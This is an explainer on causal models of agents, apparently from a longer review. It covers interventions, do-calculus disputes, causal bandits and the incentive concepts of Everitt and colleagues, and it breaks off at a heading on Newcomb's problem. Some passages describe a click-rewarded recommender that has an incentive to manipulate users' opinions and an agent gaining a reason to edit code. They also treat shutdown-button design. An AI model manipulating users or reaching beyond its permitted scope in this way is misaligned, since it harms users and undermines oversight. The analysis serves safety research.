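| No past measurements, 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction is not enough to show that an agent has understood the mechanism. GPT-5.2's results with measurements alone suggest why. Every arrow it proposed was correct, but it found only about a third of the real ones. These included the arrows into the frequency, and it also found their coefficients, which was all it needed to predict the second crystal's frequency. Because that crystal's other properties were visible, the agent did not have to work out how they affected one another, which it would need to know to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them.

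The difference between 92% and 80% is a weak reason to prefer measurements, since each setting had at most 50 graphs with one attempt at each, so 12 percentage points amount to at most six tasks. The evidence that combining measurements with interventions improves the graph score is stronger, because the improvement also appeared with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and on models with four variables as well as six.

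Larger causal models were harder. With seven variables, GPT-5.2 predicted 64% of frequencies correctly, and its graphs averaged nearly five errors, while the true graphs had about ten arrows. GPT-5-mini often answered with about half of its interventions unused, and its failed attempts tended to end with equations that contradicted its own data. Requiring it to check its equations against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable models from 48% to 60%.

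In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose the interventions itself. Its accuracy on four-variable models rose from 48% to 90%, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. These results come from small artificial systems with mostly linear equations, and Yang and colleagues caution against applying them to real scientific or medical work.

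### What each notation can express

The four notations overlap a good deal. A pair ⟨D, {T}⟩ in a mixed policy scope gives the same information as a decision node D with an information link from T, or a regime indicator whose settings are rules based on T. They differ more in how they handle larger problems.

| Notation | Several decisions | Forgetting | Several agents | Choice of variables to set and use |
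|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagram | Yes | By leaving out an information link | In multi-agent versions | No, the diagram fixes them |
| Regime indicators | Yes, with one indicator each | By leaving a variable out of a rule | No label for who intervenes | Yes, through the indicators' settings |
| Mixed policy scope | Yes, with one pair each | By leaving a variable out of a context | No, there is a single reward | Yes |
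| SCDP | Yes | By making memory a variable or a decision | Not yet | Only what to remember |

Suppose the agent must later decide whether to withdraw an update. If no information link runs from T to this second decision, the agent has forgotten whether the alarm went off. In the study of influence diagrams, an agent has "perfect recall" if it remembers all earlier observations and decisions whenever it makes a decision. It has "sufficient recall" if it remembers enough to choose as well as it could with a complete record.

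Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams, which assign each decision and utility node to a particular agent. In the release example, the vendor could have a decision node for how carefully to check its code and a utility node for its profits, while D and B would belong to the company's AI agent. Structural causal games add the equations of an SCM to these diagrams. Benthall and Lujan have so far defined their models for one agent but plan to extend them to several.

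All four notations can mark both what an agent sets and what it sees, although regime indicators mark what it sees only if their settings include rules that respond to observations. None of the notations marks accountability. Even a utility node represents only what an agent is trying to achieve. For example, the company could design its AI agent to avoid outages and still be the only party that owes the customers anything. Giving the vendor a utility node that includes compensation payments would show how the prospect of paying affects its choices, but not whether it is liable.

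## Can every variable be intervened on?

The do-operator applies to any variable in a model, while an agent can set only the few in its intervention scope. In the release example, do(L = 0) is as easy to write as do(D = 0), but the AI agent cannot remove a defect. The vendor could rewrite the code, but nobody can set a person's age or place of birth, and researchers disagree about what do(x) means for such variables.

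### "No causation without manipulation"

This motto comes from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. Holland argued that a cause has to be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. An unethical or very expensive experiment still qualifies, as long as we can describe it. He compared three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam:

- "Her teacher coached her" gives a cause, because the teacher could have left her to prepare alone.
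- "She is a woman" gives only an attribute. Holland defined an effect as the difference between two outcomes for the same person, and he thought she would not be the same person if she were a man.
- "She studied" is unclear, because studying is voluntary. An experimenter could prevent her from studying, but the cause would then be the experimenter's action.

Philosophers who define causes as means for agents to bring things about face a similar difficulty, because some causes, such as the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, had no agent there to use them. In *Causal Interactionism*, Van Aken (2018) calls this the problem of scope.

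In epidemiology, much of the dispute concerns obesity. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman criticised studies that compare death rates at different levels of body mass index (BMI). People can reach a BMI of 20 through exercise, diet or liposuction, and their risk of death may depend on which they choose. Since the records don't show how each person got there, "the death rate if everyone had a BMI of 20" has no single value. Hernán and Taubman concluded that such studies violate consistency, the condition that a treatment leads to the same outcome however a person receives it. Hernán still gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a poor scientific question.

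*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, on this view, high blood pressure could not be a cause either, and epidemiologists would end up studying only interventions. Defenders replied that an intervention must be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. In their *Authors’ Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) then asked what makes an intervention well defined.

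### What do(x) means when nobody can set X

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) argues that do(obesity = x) replaces the equation for obesity and leaves all the others alone, rather than referring to a diet or an exercise programme. On this view, its effect is a property of the model and doesn't depend on how anyone became obese. He compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre, which nobody can change without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air. It still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride.

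In *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2015), Pearl quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who finds it easier to imagine a patient taking a different pill than a town having different weather. The pill could change while everything else stayed the same, but a colder day would also have required different winds and different temperatures nearby. Pearl answers that the do-operator holds those other factors at their actual values.

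If nobody can carry out do(x), its effect might seem to be a fact about the model and nothing else. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that it also helps to predict the effects of things people can do. Suppose a diet I affects life expectancy Y only through cholesterol X, and that X and Y have no hidden common cause. Then

E(Y | do(I)) = Σ_x P(x | do(I)) E(Y | do(x)).

The first factor is the diet's effect on cholesterol, and the second is the effect of cholesterol itself. If the second factor is the same for every x, no diet can lengthen life by changing cholesterol, including diets not yet invented. do(x) can also serve as an intermediate step in a derivation. For example, the derivation of the front-door formula for the effect of smoking on cancer uses do(tar), although nobody sets the amount of tar in a person's lungs.

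Researchers can test such a model indirectly. Suppose hidden factors affect both people's choice of diet and their life expectancy. Researchers can use the front-door formula to predict the diet's effect from ordinary records, then check the prediction with a randomised trial. If the trial's result differs from the prediction, the model is wrong, and its value for do(x) is no longer supported.

Pearl's reply works better against the objection that nobody can set obesity than against the objection that a BMI of 20 is too vague. He calls BMI a coarse proxy and assumes that X lists all the bodily characteristics that matter, but researchers who have recorded only BMI don't have that list. The review *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes a partial remedy, a quoted proposal to randomly assign people to several programmes that reduce weight in different ways. If health improves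 by similar amounts in all of them, the weight loss itself is the likely reason.

### Changing the information instead

Gong and Zhu (2019), in *Info Intervention*, propose a different operation for variables that nobody can set. The info intervention σ(T = t) leaves T and its equation alone, and changes only the value of T that enters the equations of the variables it affects. For a treatment T, an outcome Y and a confounder Z, with outside factors ε, the equations are:

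| Variable | No intervention | do(T = t) | σ(T = t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | f_Z(ε_Z) | f_Z(ε_Z) | f_Z(ε_Z) |
| T | f_T(Z, ε_T) | t | f_T(Z, ε_T) |
| Y | f_Y(T, Z) | f_Y(t, Z) | f_Y(t, Z) |

In the release example, the AI agent would be told under σ(T = 1) that the alarm went off, whatever the test actually found. Gong and Zhu ask, for example, what someone's income would be if their company were told that the person was 32. Because T keeps its actual value, we can also ask this about a particular group, such as people who are really 50.

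This reading is natural when the effect of age depends on what an employer believes. It is less helpful when age affects the body, because there is no message to alter. The back-door and front-door criteria and the three rules of do-calculus give the same formulas for σ as for do, so the proposal mostly changes how people interpret an answer.

*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews several related suggestions from researchers who study discrimination. VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson propose asking about things people can change, such as education, and about how racial classification leads to different outcomes. Weinberger proposes changing a signal that reliably tracks the variable nobody can set. For example, an experimenter can't change an applicant's gender but can change the first name on an application.

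### Two ways to raise total cholesterol

Sometimes people can change a variable, but in several ways that have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which consists of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). Their invented figures imply the following population:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
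|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

If someone's total cholesterol is low, raising their LDL brings the total to medium and increases their risk from 40% to 80%. Raising their HDL also brings the total to medium, but reduces the risk to 10%. So "set the total to medium" doesn't determine what happens to the risk.

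The average risk in this population is 48.4%. Among people whose total cholesterol is already medium it is 60.9%, because 32 of every 44 have high LDL. A doctor can't predict a drug's effect from either figure. A drug that produced a medium total through HDL in half of its patients and through LDL in the other half would give an average risk of 45%. A randomised trial could measure this correctly without revealing that another drug with the same effect on the total would lead to a risk of 80%. When no further information is available, Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting the whole range of possible effects or answering "can't tell".

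The ambiguity can also cause errors in programs that infer causes from data. Suppose HDL also causes another disease, and researchers have measured the total but not its two parts. Raising the total through HDL increases the risk of this disease from 20% to 90%, but a program that assumes every intervention is unambiguous would report that changing the total has no effect on it. Spirtes and Scheines show that a program that allows for ambiguity would return "can't tell".

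Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In another version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total: 10% if it is low, 30% if medium and 80% if high. Setting the total to medium then gives a risk of 30% whichever way it is done, but its effect on the disease that HDL causes is still ambiguous.

### Listing the allowed interventions

Stating which interventions a model covers can remove the ambiguity. This is common in work on causal abstraction, the study of when a simple model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues included a list of allowed interventions in each model. They required that making an allowed intervention in the detailed model and then summarising the result give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the simple model. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed stricter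 versions of this requirement.

If the list allows changes only to LDL, with HDL kept low, the risk of heart disease is 40% when total cholesterol is set to low and 80% when it is set to medium. If the list allows changes only to HDL, with LDL kept low, the risks are 40% and 10%. Each list permits a consistent model of the total and heart disease, but raising the total increases the risk in the first model and reduces it in the second. Neither model can represent a high total, which requires high levels of both LDL and HDL. If the list allows both ways of reaching a medium total, no model that contains only the total and heart disease can be correct.

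More data about each patient would not necessarily help. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives a similar example in which a patient gets heart disease with high LDL and low HDL but not with the levels reversed, even though total cholesterol and all outside factors are the same in both cases. Total cholesterol therefore leaves out something that matters for the individual patient as well as for the average.

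Researchers disagree about how closely a simplified causal model must match the detailed model it summarizes. The definition in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) requires the two models to agree under every intervention on the simplified one. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) argues that this is too strict for sciences where nobody can intervene at all. It suggests keeping LDL and HDL as a pair and asking whether the pair affects heart disease, instead of using their misleading sum.

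*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) turns the requirement into a test. For each intervention on the simple model, a program randomly draws compatible interventions on the detailed model and measures how much the results differ. For total cholesterol, it would try both routes to a medium total. The program also changes variables that the simple model leaves out, since any effect of these on the summary is an error too. The error depends on how often the program draws each route, so a low error is reassuring only if the draws resemble what people would do.

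Someone also has to decide which real actions count as which interventions. Under one seemingly natural rule, a drug counts as an intervention on total cholesterol only if it changes the total and everything else then responds as the model predicts. No experiment could then show that the model was wrong, because a drug with unexpected effects would not count as an intervention on the total. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that any interpretation satisfying four plausible requirements is circular in this way. A modeller who wants a model that experiments can refute therefore has to give up at least one of the four.

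Beckers, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock developed a different approach, in which a causal model can include constraints. For example, a model can contain LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, with the constraint that the total is the sum of the other two. An ordinary SCM would let us set all three to values that don't add up. With the constraint, nobody can raise the total while both parts stay the same, so anyone who wants to raise it has to say which part changes.

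### Experimenting on a variable within reach

Sometimes an experiment on one variable can show the effect of another that the experimenter can't set. Bareinboim and Pearl studied when such surrogate experiments are sufficient. Suppose that diet affects heart disease only by changing LDL cholesterol. One hidden factor affects both diet and LDL, and another affects both diet and heart disease.

Ordinary records can't identify the effect of LDL here. The path from LDL back through diet to heart disease is open unless we condition on diet. But diet is also a collider between the two hidden factors, so conditioning on it opens a path through them. Assigning the diet by experiment removes all the arrows into Z and closes both paths. Rules 3 and 2 of the do-calculus then give

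P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, do(z)).

Pearl writes the result as P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z)). Suppose researchers put 1,000 people on the diet, 300 of them have high LDL, and 60 of those 300 develop heart disease. The risk under do(high LDL) is then 0.06/0.30, or 20%, although nobody set anyone's LDL.

The method fails if LDL and heart disease have a hidden common cause, such as a gene. People with high LDL would then differ from the rest even when everyone is on the same diet, and researchers would have to set LDL itself. It also fails if the diet affects heart disease in another way, such as through HDL. The diet experiment doesn't show which of these situations holds. Pearl similarly argues that, without a causal model, a program that learns by trial and error can't determine whether the actions it has tried are enough to predict the effect of one it hasn't.

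### Advice that a person can follow

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision by a computer program, such as a refused loan. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues base this advice on a causal model of the applicant's circumstances and sort the features that the program uses into three groups:

- **Actionable** features, such as savings, are in the applicant's intervention scope.
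- **Mutable but non-actionable** features, such as a credit score, change only as a consequence of other things. They can be in the applicant's influence scope, but not in the intervention scope.
- **Immutable** features, such as place of birth, are in neither.

The causal model can make the advice less demanding. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 20 scores 90. If income and savings were unrelated, the applicant would need to earn 10 more. But suppose savings equal half of income plus an outside factor U, which is −5 for this applicant. Earning 5 more then raises savings to 22.5 and the score to 55 + 45 = 100.

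"Earn 5 more" can be as ambiguous as "set the total to medium". If the bank also gives points for years in the same job, a pay rise would help, but moving to a new job for the same increase in salary might not. Useful advice has to specify the action as well as the feature to change.

If the bank's program counts place of birth against the applicant, no advice can help the applicant change it. An auditor could still test whether the program uses place of birth by submitting the same application with a different one, which would be an info intervention. The applicant could not honestly do the same to get the loan.

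## What changes when an agent can set or see more?

An agent can ignore any extra variable it sees, so extra information never lowers the best reward it could achieve. Extra control can lower that reward, because when an agent sets a variable, it replaces the equation that governed it, and that equation may have done something useful that the agent can't reproduce.

### When taking control lowers the reward

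Lee and Bareinboim demonstrate this with a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. The agent can set X₁ and X₂, it can see C, and it wants the reward Y to be 1. It can't see two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, or a noise term ε, which is 1 with probability 0.2. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If nobody intervenes, the equations are:

- C = U₁
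- X₁ = U₁ ⊕ ε
- X₂ = U₂ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ C
- Y = 1 if C = 1 or X₂ = U₂, and otherwise 0

When C = 1, the reward is certain. When C = 0, it depends on whether X₂ matches the hidden coin U₂.

If the agent leaves the system alone, X₁ and C both copy U₁, so they cancel out in the equation for X₂ and X₂ matches U₂, unless the noise flips X₁ (ε = 1). The reward is 0 only when C = 0 and ε = 1, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the average reward is 0.9.

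An agent that sets both X₁ and X₂ does worse. Nothing it can see is related to U₂, so its choice of X₂ matches U₂ only half the time. The reward is 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average is 0.75.

The agent does best if it sets X₁ equal to C and leaves X₂ alone. This removes the noise, X₂ always matches U₂, and the average reward is 1.0.

Setting X₂ does harm because it cuts the arrow from U₂ to X₂. The original equation copied the result of a coin flip that the agent can't see, and no rule based on C and X₁ can reproduce that result. Designers often let a learning program set every available variable and use all the context. Such a program would never earn more than 0.75 here, however long it trained.

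The agent doesn't need to see C to earn 1.0 in this model. If it fixes X₁ at 0, X₂ matches U₂ whenever C = 0, which is the only time the match matters. But if the reward depended only on the match, leaving the system alone would earn 0.8, fixing X₁ at either value would earn 0.5, and setting X₁ equal to C would still earn 1.0.

Lee and Bareinboim also give a condition under which an agent can take over a variable without risking a lower average reward. The context the agent uses must block every back-door path from that variable to the reward, and the variable must not affect the context. The agent could then imitate the old equation well enough to earn the same average reward, and it may find a better rule. X₁ meets this condition because C blocks the path through U₁, but X₂ does not because U₂ affects both X₂ and the reward.

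In the release example, D meets the condition if the engineers looked only at the alarm, but not if they also read the vendor's change log.

### Which variables are worth setting

An agent that doesn't know the equations must learn by trial and error which interventions work. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem when the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", and learns about each from the rewards it gets. Lee and Bareinboim's *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018) studies the case in which the agent knows the causal graph and every arm is an intervention that fixes some set of variables, or none.

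The number of arms grows quickly. An agent can set each binary variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so ten such variables give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arms. The graph can rule out many of them in two steps:

- Discard any set that includes a variable whose setting makes no difference. If Z affects the reward only through X, setting both is the same as setting X.
- Discard any set that another set always equals or beats, whatever the equations are.

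The remaining sets are called possibly optimal minimal intervention sets. Each is the best choice in at least one model with the same graph. If the reward has no hidden common cause with any of the variables that affect it, the only remaining set consists of all the reward's direct causes.

Hidden common causes make other sets worth trying. In the chain Z → X → Y, the answer depends on which variables they affect:

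| Hidden common causes | Worth trying |
|---|---|
| None | Set X |
| Of Z and Y | Set nothing, or set X |
| Of X and Y | Set Z, or set X |
| One of Z and Y, another of X and Y | Set nothing, set Z, or set X |

Lee and Bareinboim give a model in which Z and Y have a hidden common cause, U, and the agent does best by setting nothing. U is a fair coin, Z = 1 − U, X copies Z, and the reward is Y = X ⊕ U. If the agent sets nothing, X always differs from U and the reward is always 1. If the agent fixes X at either value, X differs from U only half the time, and the average reward falls to 0.5.

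The general test uses a set of variables called the "interventional border". To find it, we restrict the graph to the reward and the variables that affect it, then build a group starting with the reward. We keep adding any variable that is downstream of a member or shares a hidden common cause with one. When there is nothing left to add, the border is the set of variables outside the group that directly cause a member. To test a candidate set, we delete all arrows into its variables and find the border in the resulting graph. The set is possibly optimal exactly when it equals that border.

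In the coin model, the group starts with Y. We add Z because the coin links Z to Y, and then X because it is downstream of Z. The border is empty, so setting nothing is possibly optimal. To test setting Z, we delete the arrows into Z, which also removes its link to the coin. The group is then just Y, and its border is X rather than Z, so setting Z is never the only best choice.

This method assumes that the agent can set every variable except the reward. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) drops that assumption. In its example, diet affects heart failure only by changing cholesterol, and a hidden factor affects both diet and heart failure. If doctors could set cholesterol directly, the only options worth trying would be to set it or to do nothing, because changing the diet could do no better than setting cholesterol to its best level.

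But nobody can set cholesterol directly, and crossing it off the list would leave only "do nothing". The correct method is to remove cholesterol from the graph, draw an arrow straight from diet to heart failure, and then apply the test. Changing the diet is now possibly optimal. So when an agent loses control of one variable, another that wasn't worth setting before can become worth setting.

Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, consider an agent that can set only one variable but can choose its value after seeing everything upstream. They assume there are no hidden common causes. The list of variables worth testing starts with all the reward's direct causes. If there are two, A₁ and A₂, the list may also include a variable further back that reaches each of them by a separate route, because setting it could bring both closer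 to their best values. The same reasoning applies to pairs that include an added variable, so the list can extend further back still. They prove that every graph has exactly one smallest list of this kind, and they give a fast algorithm for finding it.

### When an action or an observation is redundant

For mixed policies, which can set several variables in response to context, Lee and Bareinboim give two conditions for a scope to contain nothing superfluous:

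- Every variable that the agent sets must affect the reward, directly or through other variables.
- Every observation must carry information about the reward that the other observations used for the same action don't provide. To check this, we delete the action from the graph and test whether the other observations separate this one from the reward.

In the release example, D affects the benefit, so it meets the condition for actions. The path T ← L → F → B is still open when D is deleted, so the alarm T meets the condition for observations. If the agent could also see the defect L, observing it would block the path and make the alarm redundant.

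These conditions test whether removing an action or observation could change the result of some policy, even a bad one. An observation can therefore pass the test and still be useless to an agent that chooses well. Suppose two of an agent's actions depend on a coin toss that has no other connection to the reward. The coin coordinates the actions, so ignoring it could change the average reward. But the average over heads and tails can't exceed the average for the better side, so the agent would do at least as well by always acting as if that side had come up.

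In the model with U₁ and U₂, the agent has 15 possible scopes, but only two are both possibly optimal and non-redundant. In one, the agent sets X₁ in response to C, and in the other it sets X₂ in response to C. Setting both variables can't achieve more than setting X₂ alone, because X₁ affects the reward only through X₂.

Redundant observations make the best rule harder to find, though they don't lower the best achievable reward. An agent with one yes-or-no decision and no observations has two fixed rules to compare. One yes-or-no observation raises the number to four, two raise it to 16, and three raise it to 256.

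### What an agent would gain from seeing or controlling a variable

Comparing scopes also helps to predict what an agent will try to do. Suppose that the company gains 1 from each release and loses 5 from each outage, so that the benefit is B = D − 5F. The agent's best average benefit depends on what it can see and set:

| What the agent can do | Best policy | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Release or hold back, without any information | Release everything | 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
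| See the alarm | Release what passes the test | 0.83 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.73 |
| See the defect | Release what is sound | 0.9 |
| Remove the defect | Remove it and release everything | 1.0 |

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts that distinguish the reasons an agent might care about a variable. Each has a test based on the causal influence diagram (CID), a graph that marks decisions and utilities.

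**Value of information** is the increase in the best achievable utility when the agent can see a variable before it decides. Seeing the alarm raises that utility from 0.5 to 0.73, so the alarm's value of information is 0.23. For an agent that already sees the alarm, seeing the defect adds another 0.17. To test for value of information, we add an information link from the variable to the decision if there isn't one. The variable can be valuable only if some path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision, and the decision and the agent's other observations don't block that path. The test doesn't apply to variables downstream of the decision, such as the outage, because the link would create a loop.

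**Value of control** is the increase in the best achievable utility when the agent can also choose a variable's equation, using only the inputs that the old equation had. Control of the defect is worth 1.0 − 0.73 = 0.27 to an agent that sees the alarm. Control of the alarm is worth 0.9 − 0.73 = 0.17, because the agent could make it go off exactly when there is a defect, and then release every sound update and no others. To apply the graphical test, we first remove any information links that can't be useful. The variable can have value of control only if a directed path still leads from it to a utility node.

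A **response incentive** exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in a variable. To test for one, we again remove useless information links, then check whether a directed path leads from the variable to the decision. The defect has a response incentive even though the agent can't see it, because removing a defect would stop some alarms, and the agent would then release updates it would otherwise have held back.

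An agent has an **instrumental control incentive** on a variable when its decision can affect its utility through that variable. The test requires a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. The outage lies on such a path, D → F → B.

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a counterfactual. Suppose an update passes the test and the agent releases it, for an average benefit of 0.88. Now suppose the agent still gets its 1 for the release, but F takes the value it would have had if the agent had held the update back. Then there is no outage, and the benefit is 1. Because this differs from 0.88, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the outage.

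For the agent that sees the alarm, the results are:

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, L | 0.17 | 0.27 | Yes | No |
| Alarm, T | 0.23 | 0.17 | Yes | No |
| Outage, F | Does not apply | 0.27 | No | Yes |

The defect and the outage have the same value of control, since an agent that could prevent either would release everything and earn 1.0. But the agent's decision affects only the outage. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program could not cause it. An earlier definition counted this as an incentive, and the paper introduced control incentives to exclude such cases.

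Widening an agent's intervention scope can turn a mere benefit into an incentive. If the company allowed its agent to edit the vendor's code before release, a path would run from the agent's decisions through L to B. The agent would then have both the ability and a reason to change the code.

The graphical tests show which incentives a graph permits, but whether an incentive is present also depends on the numbers. Suppose an outage meant a loss of 2 instead of 5. Releasing everything would then earn 0.8 on average, while releasing only the updates that pass the test would earn 0.79. The alarm would be worthless to the agent, even though the graph would be the same.

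### Responding to something the agent can't see

The difference between value of information and a response incentive matters for fairness. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. Gender affects neither the school nor the grades.

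The program has a response incentive on race, because race affects the school and the school helps to predict grades. It has no such incentive on gender, which it can see but which doesn't help to predict grades. Race has no value of information, because seeing it wouldn't improve the prediction when the program can already see the school. So a designer who checked only whether the program would benefit from seeing race would miss the response incentive.

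A decision is "counterfactually fair" with respect to race if changing the applicant's race, and whatever follows from it, would leave the decision the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this standard exactly when there is a response incentive on race.

The university could prevent this by hiding the school from the program. The response incentive on race would disappear, but race would now have value of information, since the program could use it to infer something about the school. If another input were correlated with race, the program would have a reason to use that input. Narrowing the observation scope therefore works only if nothing else supplies the missing information.

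In other cases, designers want a response incentive. For example, a shutdown button should affect what an AI system does. If the system gains nothing from any observation through which the button could affect its decision, at least one optimal policy does not respond to the button.

### Removing the incentive but leaving the ability

Taking away an agent's ability to influence a variable is often impractical. For example, a program that recommends posts will affect people's opinions as long as they read what it recommends. If its reward is the number of clicks, it also has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, since people with more predictable or more extreme views may click more.

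Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the reward instead. A separate model, trained on the user's original preferences, predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the program is rewarded for predicted clicks rather than real ones. Changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. The model must predict what the original user would do, because the incentive would return if its predictions reflected how earlier posts had changed the user's opinions.

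*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. It calls part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what its value should be and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical even to rank them. The price of an asset may be another, since deliberately influencing it can count as illegal market manipulation.

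Their path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variables. The designer chooses a default action ā. To score another action a, the designer lets everything else respond to a but gives the delicate variables Z the values they would have had under ā. Ordinary training would maximise U(a, Z_a), the utility when Z responds to the chosen action. The path-specific objective is U(a, Z_ā) instead.

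Suppose a neutral post gets 10 clicks. An inflammatory post would get 8 from a user in the same mood, but it also makes the user angrier, which leads to 5 more. A program rewarded for clicks chooses the inflammatory post, because it gets 13 in total. Under a path-specific objective with the neutral post as the default, the 5 clicks caused by anger don't count, so the inflammatory post scores 8 and the program chooses the neutral one.

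The program will still sometimes affect the user's mood. If the inflammatory post were worth 11 clicks to a user in an unchanged mood, the program would choose it under either objective. The user would get angrier as a side effect, although the program would gain nothing from that anger. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not the influence helps it gain utility.

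Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variables to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to protection against accidents rather than attacks. Making users type out a deletion command in full prevents accidental deletions, but it won't stop someone who wants to destroy the files. A path-specific objective is suitable when accidents are unlikely but deliberate manipulation would be easy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but they say that proving a system is stable remains an open challenge.

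The score also depends on how the user would have responded to one post while in the mood that a different post would have produced. That combination never happened, and experiments can identify such quantities only for effects within a single time step. Designers have to calculate the rest from a causal model, and a mistake in the model could bring the incentive back.

Removing an instrumental control incentive also limits what an agent can intend. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The path-specific objective removes every such path through the delicate variables. By this criterion, the agent therefore cannot change those variables intentionally, but this does not settle whether anyone is responsible for the remaining side effects.

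### How far the graphical tests can be trusted

A graphical test is "complete" if, whenever it fails to rule out an incentive, the incentive exists in at least one model with that graph, so no better test could be made from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that their four tests are complete for a single decision. This covers both a program that makes one prediction at a time and an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start.

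When an agent makes several decisions, whether a test for value of information is complete depends on what the agent remembers. Chris van Merwijk and colleagues proved in 2022 that one such test is complete for agents with sufficient recall, meaning agents that never forget anything useful. Their result covers observations of ordinary variables, but not memories of the agent's own past decisions.

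Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study agents that forget useful things. In their simplest example, an agent sees a coin toss and then makes a first choice, which has no direct effect on its reward. Later, when it has forgotten the coin, it must name the side that came up. If it remembers its first choice, it can use that choice to record the result and always be right. Otherwise it is right half the time. Remembering the choice is therefore worth 0.5, but earlier tests could not determine whether such a memory could have value.

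An agent that makes two choices doesn't always benefit from remembering the first. If the first choice didn't depend on anything the agent had seen, the agent could settle both in advance, so remembering the first would not help.

Lee and Bareinboim's work on mixed policies gives the most powerful test for forgetful agents. When the test's conditions hold, the agent can safely ignore certain observations. One condition is that, once we know the agent's actions and its remaining observations, knowing the rule that produced those actions doesn't help us predict the reward. The coin example violates this condition because, if we know only that the agent said "heads", knowing whether it was following its note still helps us predict the reward.

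Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in a wide class of graphs. If every action affects the reward, every observation passes the basic test for new information, and the condition fails throughout the graph, then each observation is valuable in some model with that graph. They leave open whether the test's other conditions are also necessary, so an observation whose value the test doesn't rule out might still have no value in any model with that graph.

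All these results also assume that the graph is correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know much of the graph because they built the agent and chose its objective. They add that the tests can't compare the strengths of two incentives, and that CIDs are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

The incentives describe optimal policies. Carey and colleagues say that they predict behaviour only imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A badly trained release agent might ignore the alarm or hold back every update that arrives on a Friday, and we could not predict either from the graph.

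Even perfect training wouldn't rule out all unwanted behaviour, because a response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to the variable. Suppose an agent has to choose between two equally good updates. It could choose by vendor name without losing anything, so some optimal policies would favour a particular vendor even though the agent has no incentive to.

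## Is an agent's own choice an intervention?

An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. But an AI agent's choice depends on its training, its instructions and what it observes, even while it deliberates. The agent can take its choice as evidence about these causes and their other effects if it treats the choice as an observation, but not if it treats it as an intervention.

Two theories of rational choice disagree about whether an agent should treat its own action as an observation or an intervention. **Evidential decision theory** (EDT) recommends the action with the highest E[U | D = d, obs], the expected utility given that the agent takes the action and has made certain observations. **Causal decision theory** (CDT) recommends the action with the highest E[U | do(D = d), obs].

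The theories usually agree. In the release example, both formulas give the same expected benefit for an agent that bases its decision on the alarm T, because T blocks the back-door path from the decision to the outage. The theories can differ when something the agent can't see affects both its choice and the outcome.

### Newcomb's problem

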